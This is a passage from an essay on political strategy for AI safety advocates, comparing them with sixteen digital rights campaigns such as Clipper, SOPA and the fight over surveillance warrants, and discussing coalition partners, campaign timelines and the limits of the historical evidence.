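Six weeks later somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Leicht had feared this kind of association. The article counters that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives. Alex McCoy of Humans First adds that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

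Some AI safety advocates worry most about partners who agree with them for incompatible reasons. People who oppose a data centre because of its water use might be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere, which would not slow AI development. It helps to ask whether an opponent could satisfy such a partner separately. The government won over the telephone companies this way in 1994 with $500 million, and Ted Cruz nearly won over Marsha Blackburn in 2025 by offering to exempt Tennessee's law protecting musicians. The surveillance alliance is harder to divide, because a warrant rule that protects conservatives from the FBI protects progressives too.

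This reassurance has a limit. Some AI safety advocates want drastic measures, such as an international halt to frontier development, which would require sacrifices to maintain. Partners who never accepted the argument about losing control of AI would have little reason to keep making them.

### Where the comparison is weak

Digital rights groups have mostly resisted state power, while AI safety advocates mostly ask for more of it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, for example, resemble the export licensing that EFF fought in the 1990s. The victories over Clipper and SOPA are therefore poor guides for AI safety advocates. The campaigns for privacy laws are better guides because they also sought regulators with powers over companies. Those campaigns have a much more mixed record.

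The FBI, the NSA or other intelligence agencies were the main opponents in five of the sixteen campaigns. Such agencies could be valuable allies for AI safety advocates because they have the expertise to test dangerous models, good reasons to worry about foreign spies stealing those models, and influence in Congress. But relying on them would make it harder for digital rights groups to join, as the NSA's request that companies pause their cryptography research suggests.

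Some AI safety campaigners also think they have less time than digital rights campaigns have taken. The GDPR took more than four years from proposal to adoption and the AI Act took three, while the warrant campaign has gone on for thirteen. PauseAI's British director takes hope from the campaign against slavery, but Transformer points out that abolitionists needed twenty years to end Britain's slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery itself. People who expect AI to become uncontrollable within a few years can't plan for a campaign that long. They also have more reason to accept a flawed federal bill now, whereas EPIC can defend state laws and wait. The two camps could therefore disagree about whether to accept a compromise even if they agreed about its contents.

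These sixteen campaigns are prominent ones that left good records, and the sample omits coalitions that never formed, some of which would be informative. Van Dyke and Amos, for example, describe a strike by day-care workers in Berlin that feminist organisations never joined, largely because nobody belonged to both groups and could make the case. The campaigns also share members and causes (the Snowden disclosures affected at least three), so they amount to fewer than sixteen independent tests. Dividing them differently would change the number of wins and losses. The failed attempt in 2023 to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill could count as a separate loss for blocking, and the removal of AI preemption from the same annual bill in 2025 as a separate win.

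Much of the history also comes from people who took part. Officials and lobbyists recalled the Clipper fight some 25 years later, SOPA's organisers supplied most of the figures for their own protest, and Mike Davis is the source for his text message to Trump about the moratorium. Academic research only partly makes up for this. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, whose author spent seven years studying 1,700 advocacy coalitions, reports that there was little evidence on whether working in coalition brings success. Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of right-wing coalitions, although conservatives were essential partners in the fights over SOPA, surveillance and the moratorium.
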